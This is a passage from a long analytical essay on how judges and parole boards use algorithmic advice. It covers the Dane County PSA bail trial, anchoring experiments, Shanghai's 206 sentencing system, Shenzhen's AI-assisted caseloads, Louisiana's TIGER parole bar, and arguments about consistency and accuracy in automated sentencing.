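Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the PSA made commissioners' decisions more accurate. They counted a decision as an error if it gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or cash bail to someone who would have behaved without it. The second kind of error cannot be observed, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

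Randomisation avoids this problem when comparing the commissioner alone with the commissioner who saw the PSA. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants, with 75 in each released on signature bonds. Without the PSA, 22 of those released are rearrested, and with it only 20 are. The groups are alike, so about the same number in each would have been rearrested if everyone had been released. The 25 people given cash bail with the PSA must therefore include about two more who would have been rearrested, and about two fewer who would not. The researchers can work out the change in both kinds of error without knowing which individuals were given cash bail needlessly.

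In the real trial, giving extra weight to the PSA's recommendations changed the judges' decisions, but there was no significant improvement in accuracy. The judges also did not override the PSA more successfully when they saw it.

The PSA alone is harder to assess because no defendants had their bail set by it. When the PSA would have released someone but the commissioner set cash bail, nobody knows how that release would have turned out. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioners did, especially on non-white defendants.

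Whether that makes the PSA worse overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. For preventing violent crime, the commissioner alone did better than the PSA alone if one needless cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as one violent offence by a released person. For preventing missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63 times as much as one missed date. Below those thresholds, the data did not show which was better.

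They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, and asked it to set bail. It too did worse than the human judges. This is weak evidence about what current models could do, and Llama 3 did not have the police account or the lawyers' arguments that the commissioners had. The PSA results also cover only one tool. Other studies claim that better algorithms would beat judges, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations.

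### Warnings and anchors in the laboratory

Experiments make it easy to change one feature of the advice at a time, which field studies rarely allow. Most of these experiments use members of the public, who have no caseload and no career at stake. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes one such experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), people who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the score itself. When the risk was high, the score also affected their predictions differently for black and white defendants.

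A later experiment by Green and Chen (2021), with 2,140 members of the public, found that seeing a risk score made participants more sensitive to risk when they decided whether to detain someone before trial. So a score can change how much weight people give to risk as well as how high they believe it to be. This is a serious problem for sentencing, because a judge who sees a precise figure for risk and none for desert may give more weight to risk without meaning to.

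In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warning that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires for COMPAS scores. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and used fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warning changed participants' risk estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions. Judges might respond differently, since they are used to evidence that comes with qualifications. Still, the experiment gives the court no reason to think its warning works, and it suggests that judges could sincerely report having discounted a score yet make the same decision they would have made without the warning.

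Risk scores and predicted sentences may also influence judges in different ways. A predicted sentence is in months, like the sentence itself, so it can act as an anchor, a number seen first that pulls a later numerical judgment towards it. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll a pair of dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either 3 or 9, and this number became the prosecutor's demand in months. Those who rolled 3 gave about five months on average and those who rolled 9 gave about eight, a difference of between two and three months, although they had every reason to think the number was random.

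Something similar happens in real courts. Albright describes a study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012) of cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines. Sentences moved towards the wrong figure. These judges had the whole case in front of them and could have checked the calculation, so the study is closer to the danger of a faulty sentence predictor than anything in the bail studies. The Dane County results therefore don't show that judges would also give little weight to a machine that recommended 36 months.

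### Judges and language models

Unlike the PSA, a language model can give a judge an argument along with its answer. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o applied the precedent correctly, and its decisions were not affected by sympathy for the defendant, which was legally irrelevant. Law students had decided in the same way, but the judges had been influenced by sympathy.

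Posner and Saran put the model in the judge's place, so their experiment doesn't measure how much weight a judge would give its advice. But it suggests where a judge and the model would disagree. A judge who felt sympathy for a defendant might read GPT-4o's draft and realise that this feeling had no legal relevance, or might conclude that the model had missed what mattered about the case. In an ordinary sentencing hearing, the second reaction would often be right, because remorse or a hard childhood can be a lawful reason for leniency.

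An experiment to measure how much weight judges give AI drafts would have to give some judges a sound draft and others a draft with a planted mistake, and vary whether they read it before or after reaching a view. The order matters because, as discussed with Rotterdam's trial of AI drafting, a judge who reads the draft first may not yet have any reasons to compare it with.

### When judges defer and when they discount

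Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence should lead one to reject it. The opposite error is to discount useful advice because it comes from a machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the field studies that judges rely too much on risk scores, which they think should calm fears of automation bias. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* describes judges as often ignoring these tools.

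Frequent overrides don't rule out automation bias, because a judge who rejects 30% of a tool's recommendations may be rejecting the good ones and accepting the bad ones. To detect the bias, researchers need cases in which they know the advice was wrong. The miscalculated guidelines were such a case, and judges did follow them. Frequent overrides also don't prove that judges are prejudiced against machines. In Virginia, judges often departed from the score because they cared about something it did not measure.

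Judges seem to defer more when departing from the advice could have bad consequences for them, as in Kentucky or shortly before an election. A number in the same units as the decision also seems to influence them more than a score from 1 to 6. A recommendation may matter more when the judge finds the case close, as Asmus did. But decisions also changed in Kentucky's easiest cases, so fear of blame explains the change there better than doubt about the defendant.

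Judges discount a tool more readily when it conflicts with a purpose they take seriously, when they have information it lacks, or when ignoring it has no consequences for them. They also seem to rely on it less as they gain experience with it, since use of the scores faded in both Virginia and Kentucky. A court system that introduces a tool should therefore not treat the first few months as a guide to later years.

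The sentencing model that started this dispute would have features from both lists. It would give a figure in months, which encourages anchoring. But Chen and colleagues wanted reviewing judges to see the figure after the presiding judge had chosen a sentence, and someone who already has a number in mind is harder to anchor. The prediction would probably carry more weight if the software showed it at the start of the case, even under the same official rule about weight.

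### Does a rule about weight control the weight?

In most of these places, the official rule was that the tool's output was advice and the judge decided the sentence. But the weight judges gave that advice varied too much between judges and from year to year for the rule to have determined it. Virginia's rule for sex offenders did not even determine the direction of the effect, since sentences became shorter while judges used a tool that could officially only lengthen them.

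Rules can still influence judges if they make departing from the advice take more effort. In Virginia, judges had to explain in writing any sentence outside the guideline range on the cover sheet, and they stayed within the guidelines about 80% of the time. The same sheet had a box that was ticked to recommend alternative punishment. Judges could ignore that recommendation without explanation, and they diverted fewer than half of the people who received it. The comparison isn't perfect, since a range is easier to satisfy than a single recommendation. But it suggests that requiring judges to give reasons influences them more than telling them how much the advice should count.

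The Wisconsin court's rule that a COMPAS score must not be "determinative" has no such mechanism. The warning that comes with it failed to change decisions in an experiment, and a judge can satisfy the rule by writing down other reasons. In Virginia, offenders on one side of a cutoff got sentences 23% shorter than nearly identical offenders on the other. An appeal court that reviews one sentence at a time will not see a pattern like that, because each sentence could have looked reasonable on its own.

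A court system can measure how much weight its judges give a tool by withholding the output in a random share of cases, as Dane County did, or by having judges record a provisional sentence before they see it. Dane County stopped randomizing before it had the final results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a December 2019 memo, announced that the county would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020. The final report came out four years later and found that the PSA had not improved any outcome the study measured.

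## When advice turns into a decision

Virginia's judges could ignore the box recommending alternative punishment without explaining why, and they did so more than half the time. If they had needed a superior's permission, they would probably have followed the recommendation in many more cases, although the state could still have called it advice. Informing a judge and replacing one are therefore two ends of a scale. A system's place on it depends on who can still change the outcome after the software produces its output, and how hard it is for them to do so.

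### Five steps between informing and automating

| Step | Who can change the outcome | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks a sentence the judge has already chosen | The judge | Almost nothing, if the judge may dismiss the check |
| Software shows a figure before the judge chooses | The judge | The effort of thinking past a number already on the screen |
| The judge must justify departing from the figure | The judge, sometimes only with a superior's agreement | Time, written reasons and perhaps the superior's disapproval |
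| A score bars the person from a hearing | Lawmakers or the officials who choose the score, but nobody who deals with the individual case | Changing the rule for everyone |
| Software issues the sentence without a judge | A higher court, if there is a right of appeal | The defendant must bring the appeal, possibly from prison |

The person who has to argue for a different sentence changes as one moves down the table. When software checks a sentence the judge has already chosen, someone has to give the judge a reason to change it. When judges must justify departures from the software's recommendation, they have to make the case for a different sentence. When software issues the sentence, the defendant has to argue against it.

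If rejecting the software's figure takes even modest effort, many decisions can shift from the judge to the software. Suppose a judge disagrees with the figure in 30 cases out of 100. If rejecting it takes no effort, the judge rejects it 30 times. If each rejection requires an hour's memo to the president of the court, the judge may write one only for the eight cases that seem most unjust. The software's figure then determines the outcome in the other 22, though no rule has reduced the judge's power.

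A check can constrain judges even when it comes late. Chen and colleagues wanted their 2019 model to check sentences in the review phase. This seems like the mildest use in the table, but it would in effect require judges to justify departures from the model if every disagreement went automatically to the presiding judge's superiors.

### Shanghai's 206 system

Chinese courts use software at several of these steps. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) cites a 2023 report that 91% of the country's courts used "smart sentencing tools". The best-documented system is Shanghai's "206", which *Access to technology, access to justice* (Wu and Lin, 2025) examines as China's leading system for handling criminal cases.

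The Shanghai high court built the 206 system with the technology company iFlyTek. More than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised about 300 of the company's staff on legal standards, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. One of the system's early uses was to check that the file contained all the required evidence. In 2019 a Shanghai police officer said that the software made it impossible for the police to fabricate or omit evidence. The system also learns from past cases to recommend sentences, and prosecutors and judges can consult its recommendations.

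*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) describes how a prosecutor uses the system. The prosecutor enters the details of a case, such as a theft. The system then finds similar cases and predicts a sentence from more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. It also suggests whether to detain the suspect.

The prediction can affect a case long before the case reaches a judge. About 87% of Chinese criminal cases now involve "plea leniency", in which a suspect admits guilt in return for a lighter recommended sentence. Prosecutors may show the suspect a prediction of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end if the suspect pleads guilty. Defence lawyers have no access to 206 and often don't know the prosecutor is using it.

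The predicted sentence is officially just a figure shown to the suspect before an agreement, but the suspect is badly placed to question it. Imagine that courts usually give two to four years for a certain theft when the thief has repaid the victim. The prosecutor forgets to enter the repayment, and the system predicts three to five. The suspect accepts three years as a bargain, although it is the middle of the correct range. A judge who later receives a signed agreement for three years has little reason to suspect a mistake.

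The agreed sentence may then become training data. If 206 keeps learning from new verdicts, and most of those verdicts follow plea negotiations, it will learn partly from sentences its own predictions helped to set. An error that pushed sentences up would look more and more like normal court practice.

### What the acceptance rate measures

Wu and Lin obtained data from Shanghai's prosecution service. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. Cases with AI support also took 23% less time. Wu and Lin treat both results as signs of real improvement.

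The first result means that judges rejected 24.2% of recommendations instead of 34.4%, or about 30% fewer. That is convenient for prosecutors, but the rejection rate measures how often prosecutors and judges agree, and they can agree on a bad sentence. A system trained on past verdicts helps prosecutors ask for the sentences judges usually give. If a court punished theft too harshly, the system would help prosecutors ask for overly harsh sentences, and the judges would accept them.

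A judge's agreement with the prosecutor also means less if both have consulted the same system. Suppose that without the system, the prosecutor would have asked for 30 months and the judge, who had 20 in mind, would have refused. With it, both see a prediction of 26 months and settle on that. The acceptance rate goes up, but this doesn't show whether 20, 26 or 30 months was right.

The two groups of cases may also have differed from the start. Suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in routine cases and 50% in difficult ones, whether or not the prosecutor used AI. If 86% of the AI-supported cases were routine and 52% of the others were, the acceptance rates would be exactly 75.8% and 65.6% even if the system had no effect. Routine cases are also quicker, so the same difference could explain some of the time saved. Using a random draw like Dane County's to decide which cases got AI support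 would remove this problem.

Better evidence about the sentences might come from experienced judges who reviewed a sample of cases without knowing which ones had involved the system. Wu and Lin report that 206 appears to make sentences more consistent, which has some value if the cases are alike. But in their fieldwork, prosecutors who saw the recommendation first found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts of the case justified doing so. Some of the consistency may therefore come from prosecutors treating different cases as if they were the same.

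### Alerts that go to the judge's superiors

Other Chinese systems act on the judge directly. Luo (2026) reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that judges must search for algorithmically selected "similar cases" before they rule, and that court authorities often define what counts as similar. If a draft judgment departs from earlier rulings or official guidelines, the software warns the judge, and some platforms propose a correction. The judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before going ahead. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

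These alerts arrive after the judge has had a chance to think independently and draft a decision. They still put much more pressure on the judge than a number the judge can ignore, because of who receives the explanation. A defendant can read a judge's explanation of an unusual sentence in the judgment and dispute it on appeal, but may never know if the judge explained it to the court's leadership instead. The judge also has to consider what the leadership will think of a colleague who keeps setting off alerts.

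A predictor as inaccurate as the 2019 model would make this worse. Judges who had to answer each of its frequent alerts would find it easier to bring their sentences closer to the prediction. The alerts would then become rarer, and the software would look more accurate.

Such alerts could help catch judges who take bribes, since a bribe may lead to an unusually light sentence, and comparing similar cases is an easy way to find one. But the software can't distinguish a bribed judge from one who has noticed something unusual about the defendant, so the alerts' value depends largely on whether the person reading the judge's explanation is willing to accept a good one.

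Pressure on judges is also part of the system's purpose. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, argues that China's "smart courts" are meant to improve services for the public but also support a reform of how courts supervise judges and hold them responsible. When a judge gives up an unusual sentence because of an alert, the system is therefore working as intended, and someone who thinks judges should be free to pass that sentence is objecting to its primary use.

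None of this breaks China's official rule that AI only assists, which the country's top judge repeated in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). The judge still signs the judgment and is responsible for it, which may make the software's figure more attractive. Sprick suggests that judges with a difficult case may find it comforting to have AI "share responsibility", and a judge who followed the system can cite its figure if the sentence turns out to be wrong.

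Some courts are moving further down the table. Luo describes experimental systems that draft whole judgments, from the facts to the verdict, using fixed templates. Judges at a court in Jiangsu called theirs "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room to add their own views before the judgment became final. A judge who only picks from the options still formally makes the decision, but the important choice is which options the software offers.

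### Shenzhen's caseload

A judge who has the power to change a draft also needs time to do it. In Shenzhen, an AI system now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases. Judges there handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). The national average in 2024 was 354 (AsiaNews, *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent*). Dozens of other cities are due to get the system.

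A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year has about two hours and 40 minutes for each of 744 cases, including any hearing. With the previous year's 495 cases, the same judge would have had about four hours per case, roughly 80 minutes more.

Much of the missing 80 minutes may have been typing. The system has cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). If an average case needs two such documents, the saving is more than 80 minutes, and judges could be thinking about each case for as long as they did before. If it needs only one, judges spend about 25 minutes less on the rest of each case. We can't tell which is true from the caseload figures, which also combine prison sentences with contract disputes, though the two may need very different amounts of a judge's attention.

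The court could check whether judges are still making the decisions by recording how long they spend on each draft and how often they change its substance. If judges approve most drafts within a minute or two, the software is deciding those cases, even if the rule allows it only to assist.

### Louisiana's parole rule

In Louisiana, a risk score called TIGER moved most of the way from advice to decision in six years. Its makers meant it to direct counselling and training to the prisoners who needed them most, and from 2018 the state also used it as advice in parole decisions.

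TIGER helped some prisoners when it was used as advice. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports that Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years, partly because TIGER had rated him low risk. The tool it replaced used only 13 questions and rated the vast majority of prisoners medium risk. Ed Shihadeh, one of TIGER's creators, said that under the old tool "almost no one got out", and put TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the old tool.

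The score could already be decisive for people it rated less favourably. Before 2024, a panel of three could grant parole by two votes to one only if the prisoner met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating, as the amended text in the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) shows. Anyone else needed all three votes. Some board members refused everyone with a moderate or high score, so any one of them on a panel could block parole for such a prisoner. If two of the board's seven members followed that policy and panels were drawn at random, about 71% of panels would have included at least one of them, and the score would have effectively barred most moderate-risk prisoners from parole.

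The 2024 law made the ban official. Since August 1 of that year, nobody can get parole without a low-risk rating, so a worse score decides the case. A low-risk rating only gets a prisoner a hearing, where the vote must be unanimous. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024) lists other conditions, including three years without a major disciplinary offence, 100 hours of preparation for release where the prison offers it, and some education or job training. Prisoners can work towards all of these, but they can do little about their TIGER score, which relies mostly on facts from their past, such as their age at first arrest and whether they have broken parole before.

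ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a 'moderate risk'* (2025) reports that Calvin Alexander learned by letter, two months before his parole hearing in September 2024, that the state had cancelled it because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Alexander was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences and used a wheelchair. In prison he had learned a trade, attended anger management classes, started drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. But he had once broken his parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations count heavily in the score.

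Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history, but his hearing was in 2021. He was serving 40 years for carrying a gun and for drug offences. He had broken parole twice, and the prison had written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and two dollars' worth of sugar. The warden told the board that Allen had worked hard on his addiction and kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong. Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

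One success does not prove that the board was good at spotting such people, and Alexander might have been turned down at a hearing anyway. But in 2021 the board had a chance to learn things the score left out. If 40 of every 100 prisoners with a certain score will reoffend, 60 will not. A hearing is an attempt to find some of those 60, and under the new rule nobody makes that attempt.

When ProPublica reported on the rule, about 13,000 prisoners, nearly half the state's total, had moderate or high ratings that barred them from parole, though not all of them would otherwise have qualified. Seven experts told its reporters that no other state uses scores to automatically deny parole eligibility to large parts of its prison population. Several legal scholars thought the rule might unconstitutionally increase punishments after the fact.

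The statute requires a low-risk rating from a "validated" instrument that the secretary of the corrections department has approved, but it doesn't name TIGER. The secretary could make thousands of people eligible or ineligible for parole by approving a different instrument, or one with a different cutoff between low and moderate risk. Officials therefore still have discretion over parole, but they apply it to everyone at once without meeting any of them.

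### The efficiency argument and the figures

Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, defended it as a way to make the system "run more efficiently and effectively". He said the board received so many unrealistic petitions that it could not prioritize the prisoners who most deserved release. That worry is sensible in principle, since time spent on hopeless cases delays other people's.

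The number of cases the board heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023, so its own reports don't show a system under growing strain. Even a backlog would not require a ban, because the board could hear low-risk prisoners first and the others when it had time. The law instead requires the board to schedule hearings in the order applications arrive, as far as feasible, so the most deserving of the prisoners who remain eligible get no priority.

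Saving on hearings can also lead to higher prison costs. According to ProPublica, Louisiana spends about $37,000 a year on each person in state prison and about $2,200 on each person under parole supervision. Alexander, a diabetic man in his seventies, had five years left to serve in 2025. If the board would have released him, keeping him in prison for those five years will cost about $174,000 more than supervising him, not counting his medical care.

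Since the change, parole has become rare. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) reports that the board freed 185 prisoners in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in release fell from about 48% to 26%. At its old approval rate, the board would have freed about 343 people in those 714 hearings. By that calculation, the drop in hearings accounts for roughly three-quarters of the fall in parole, and stricter voting accounts for the rest.

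TIGER is responsible for only part of the drop in hearings. Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the prisoner's score. That is about 16 a month, compared with the roughly 74 hearings a month the board held before Landry took office. The true effect is larger, because the count leaves out prisoners who were never given a hearing date. But the new law also requires a longer clean disciplinary record, and Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, points out that reforms in 2017 had already led to the release of many prisoners with easier cases.

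Landry argued that released prisoners "come back into the system again and again". The corrections department's 2023 figures show that 22.2% of people released on parole returned within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full terms. Parole did not necessarily cause this difference, since the board tried to choose people who would do well. But the figures are some evidence that the board chose reasonably well when it used TIGER as one factor among several.

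The bar was still in place in May 2026, although the legislature had softened other parts of the 2024 package, for example by restoring medical parole. The state prison population had grown by about 8% in Landry's first two years, and he wanted 688 more beds at Angola (Webster and Maldonado, 2026, *Louisiana's tough-on-crime policies stand to cost public millions more*). The state has abolished ordinary parole for crimes committed after August 1, 2024, so the score now governs a shrinking group of prisoners convicted of earlier crimes.

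### Does a human overseer help?

Ben Green (2021) argues against relying on a person to make the final decision, the simple remedy that Louisiana's rule might suggest. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty or controversial tools look acceptable without correcting them.

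The second flaw often appears when critics say that a tool is inaccurate or unsuited to its job. The agency replies that a person makes the final decision, so the tool's defects need not matter much, and keeps using it without fixing it. When a bad decision follows, the agency can blame the person for trusting the tool, while the vendor says that it only sold advice. *Loomis*, which Green discusses, fits this pattern. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew about the defects of COMPAS but let judges keep using the scores because the judges kept their discretion and would receive a warning.

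Green's first claim is too strong for some of the evidence. In Dane County, the PSA alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioners did, so their disagreements with it prevented some mistakes. Louisiana's board released Allen against his score. In both places, the people in charge had heard the case and knew things that were not in the score. Someone with only the score and a few minutes has much less to correct it with. Green made a similar point about reviewers of decisions by Google's Gmail filters, who have "many cases to review" on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

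The claim about legitimacy still holds after these examples. An overseer who catches a fifth of a tool's mistakes is useful, but any justification for the tool must still account for the other four-fifths. Louisiana's case also suggests a danger that Green's argument makes easy to see. The parole board's discretion made it acceptable to use TIGER for parole, and by 2021 every prisoner in the state had a score. When legislators wanted a cutoff in 2024, they only had to remove that discretion, rather than introduce and defend a new tool.

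### Testing the remedies

Wu and Lin recommend having judges form an opinion before they consult the AI. This protects well against anchoring, and recording the opinion lets the court measure how much the AI's output changed the sentence. It takes little extra effort when the judge has already studied the file. But a judge with 744 cases a year who knows that the AI will provide a figure may write down the first number that seems plausible and then rely on the software.

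The remedy also has to apply to whoever sees the output first. In Shanghai that is often the prosecutor, and the prediction may already have led to a guilty plea by the time the judge records an independent view. Prosecutors would need to write down the sentence they thought was right before they opened the 206 system. The remedy can't help in Louisiana, because no board member considers the barred prisoner's case at all.

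In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) found that judges in Shenzhen decide a case first, have a language model write reasons for the decision, and then revise those reasons. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last. It leaves the choice of outcome with the judge, at least at the start. But judges also test a decision by writing out the reasons for it. A judge who tries to explain a five-year sentence and finds the explanation weak may reduce it to four. A model that can write a fluent defence of either sentence removes that warning, so the judge should at least note the main reasons before asking for a draft.

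Another common proposal is to require written justification. If only judges who depart from the software's output must explain themselves, the rule pushes them towards following it, as Luo's account of the alerts suggests. Requiring reasons for following the output as well would remove that imbalance. The judge would have to explain why a prediction of 36 months suited this burglar, and could not simply cite the prediction. This takes time in every case, which is a real objection in a busy court. Judges may also come to paste in the same paragraph, although a defence lawyer can attack a stock paragraph in a judgment.

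Training and explanations are easier to introduce, but Green doubts that they are enough, and the experiment in which Wisconsin's warning failed to change bail decisions supports that doubt. Training might do more if it used real cases in which the tool was wrong. But it can't supply a missing fact, and a judge who knows that a tool makes mistakes still has to work out whether it has made one this time.

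Wu and Lin also want defence lawyers to have access to the software. This would help most in plea negotiations. A lawyer could enter the forgotten repayment, see the predicted sentence fall from 3-5 years to 2-4 years, and refuse the deal. Access would also let the defence check the output, and the defendant has more reason than anyone else in the case to look for errors. Access would not help defendants without a competent lawyer, or those whose facts were entered correctly into a system trained on unjust sentences.

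Green prefers to move the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the tool only with approval. The advantage is that the agency and the public would consider the tool's primary use before any judge used it.

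Elected legislators in Louisiana voted for the bar, so democratic approval would not have been enough there. Sarah Omojola of the Vera Institute of Justice, which campaigns for criminal justice reform, told Webster and Maldonado that legislators passed the 2024 package in less than two weeks, before their staff had worked out its full cost. Green's demand for evidence would have made more difference. McMath would have had to reconcile the claim that the board was overloaded with a 40% fall in its cases, and the corrections department would have had to show how often moderate-risk prisoners whom the board had released, such as Allen, reoffended.

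## The case for letting a model decide

Patrick McMath defended Louisiana's parole bar mainly as a way to save the board's time. Some scholars make a more ambitious case for taking decisions away from people, arguing that a model might decide better. It might treat similar offenders more alike than judges do, predict their behaviour more accurately, or write more convincing reasons. The evidence for these claims varies widely, and much of it comes from decisions other than sentencing.

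### Consistency

The argument from consistency has three premises:

- Offenders whose cases are alike should get the same sentence.
- Different judges often give them different sentences.
- A fixed model gives the same sentence whenever the facts are the same.

If all three are true, replacing judges with a model would remove an injustice.

Good evidence supports the second premise. In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Jesper Ryberg (2023) cites a four-year study from Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague gave in similar cases. Researchers found comparable gaps in Massachusetts and California. Defendants can't choose their judge, so a year in prison may depend on which judge they are assigned.

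Some of the variation has a reason, though. Freiberger describes an English case in which an offender seriously injured someone with a hammer. The Crown Court imposed a three-year community order with mental health treatment, and the Court of Appeal replaced it with five years in prison. The two courts disagreed about what the sentence should achieve, and English law does not rank the purposes of sentencing. A model could end such disagreements only if someone had chosen a purpose for it. Its defenders can call this an advantage, because a legislature would have to debate the choice openly. But much of the consistency would then come from the legislature's ranking, which human judges could also follow.

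*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) makes a related argument about predictability by imagining a country founded in 2030 where people write the laws and a state-sponsored language model called Judge.AI applies them. The model can also give advisory opinions in advance. Kieffaber thinks textualists, who want judges to apply the words of a statute as written, have to welcome this. But the words of a sentencing law rarely settle the sentence. American federal law requires a term no longer than necessary, and even a model that interpreted those words perfectly would still have to decide how many months are necessary.

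The third premise is true of a model like the 2019 prison-term predictor if "the same facts" means the same text. Two prosecutors may describe identical burglaries differently, and the model has only their descriptions. Language models can also change their answer when someone rewords the question. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tested 16 of them for judicial fairness, reports widespread inconsistency, though the less consistent models tended to be less biased. It also reports that more accurate predictions went with stronger bias, possibly because a model that predicts past sentences well has also learned the prejudices in them. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer.

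The legal scholar Vincent Chiao proposed an algorithm that would show judges the sentence they and their colleagues usually give. Judges could depart from it, but Chiao expected their sentences to cluster more tightly around the average. A model that decided cases by itself would eliminate the spread. Ryberg's deeper objection is that even perfect consistency may do little good if the average sentence is wrong. Many theorists who want punishment to be proportionate to the crime think that current sentences are much too long. One of the most influential, Andreas von Hirsch, held that even the most serious crimes should seldom bring more than five years in prison.

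Suppose a burglary deserves 12 months, but half the judges give 18 and the other half give 30. Defendants then serve 12 months too many on average. A model trained on these sentences gives everyone 24 months, which is also 12 too many. Defendants who would have had a harsher judge serve six months less than before, and the others serve six months more, so the model isn't obviously an improvement.

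One might reply that a large injustice to one person is worse than the same amount of injustice shared between two. Squaring the errors gives a measure with this property. If S is the sentence, D the deserved sentence, μ the average sentence and σ² the variance (a measure of spread), then

average of (S − D)² = σ² + (μ − D)²

In the example, the judges score 36 + 144 = 180. The model removes the 36 and leaves the 144. On this measure, eliminating the spread always helps if the average stays the same, however wrong it is. But squaring makes one person's 18 extra months nine times as bad as another person's six, and Ryberg doubts anyone can work out and justify a view of this sort. The first few months of a needless prison term might even do the most damage, since people can lose their jobs and homes in that time.

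A better reply is that equal treatment has some value of its own. Ryberg answers that nobody knows how to weigh it against the value of getting sentences right. For example, we could not say whether to welcome a reform that made sentences slightly less excessive on average but much more variable. Even if that is so, the burglary example requires no such weighing, because the average stays the same. Anyone who gives equal treatment any weight has a reason to prefer the model there.

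So consistency is still a reason to automate sentencing, but only a modest one, and automation would also make it harder for sentences to change over time. Judges who think the usual sentence is too harsh can now pass lighter ones, and their colleagues may come to agree with them. A fixed model would keep giving 24 months until someone with authority over it changed it.

### Accuracy in bail decisions

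If a decision depends on a forecast and a model forecasts better than judges do, the case for letting the model decide is strong. The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used New York City bail cases to simulate what would have happened if an algorithm had chosen which defendants to jail before trial. Crime would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Racial disparities would have fallen as well.

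As in Dane County, nobody knows how defendants would have behaved if the judge had decided differently, which researchers call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for assessing a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve on. A judge may have jailed a man because he threatened a witness in the courtroom. If the algorithm's data don't mention the threat, he may look safe to release, and because he was jailed, there is no record of how he would have behaved if released.

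Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the near-random way courts assign cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of 100 similar ones. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 80 by risk and jails the ten riskiest, which leaves 70 people whose behaviour is on record. If fewer of them misbehaved than the strict judge's 70, the algorithm chose better. But in this comparison the algorithm never frees anyone the lenient judge jailed, so any estimate of how many fewer people a city could jail needs further assumptions.

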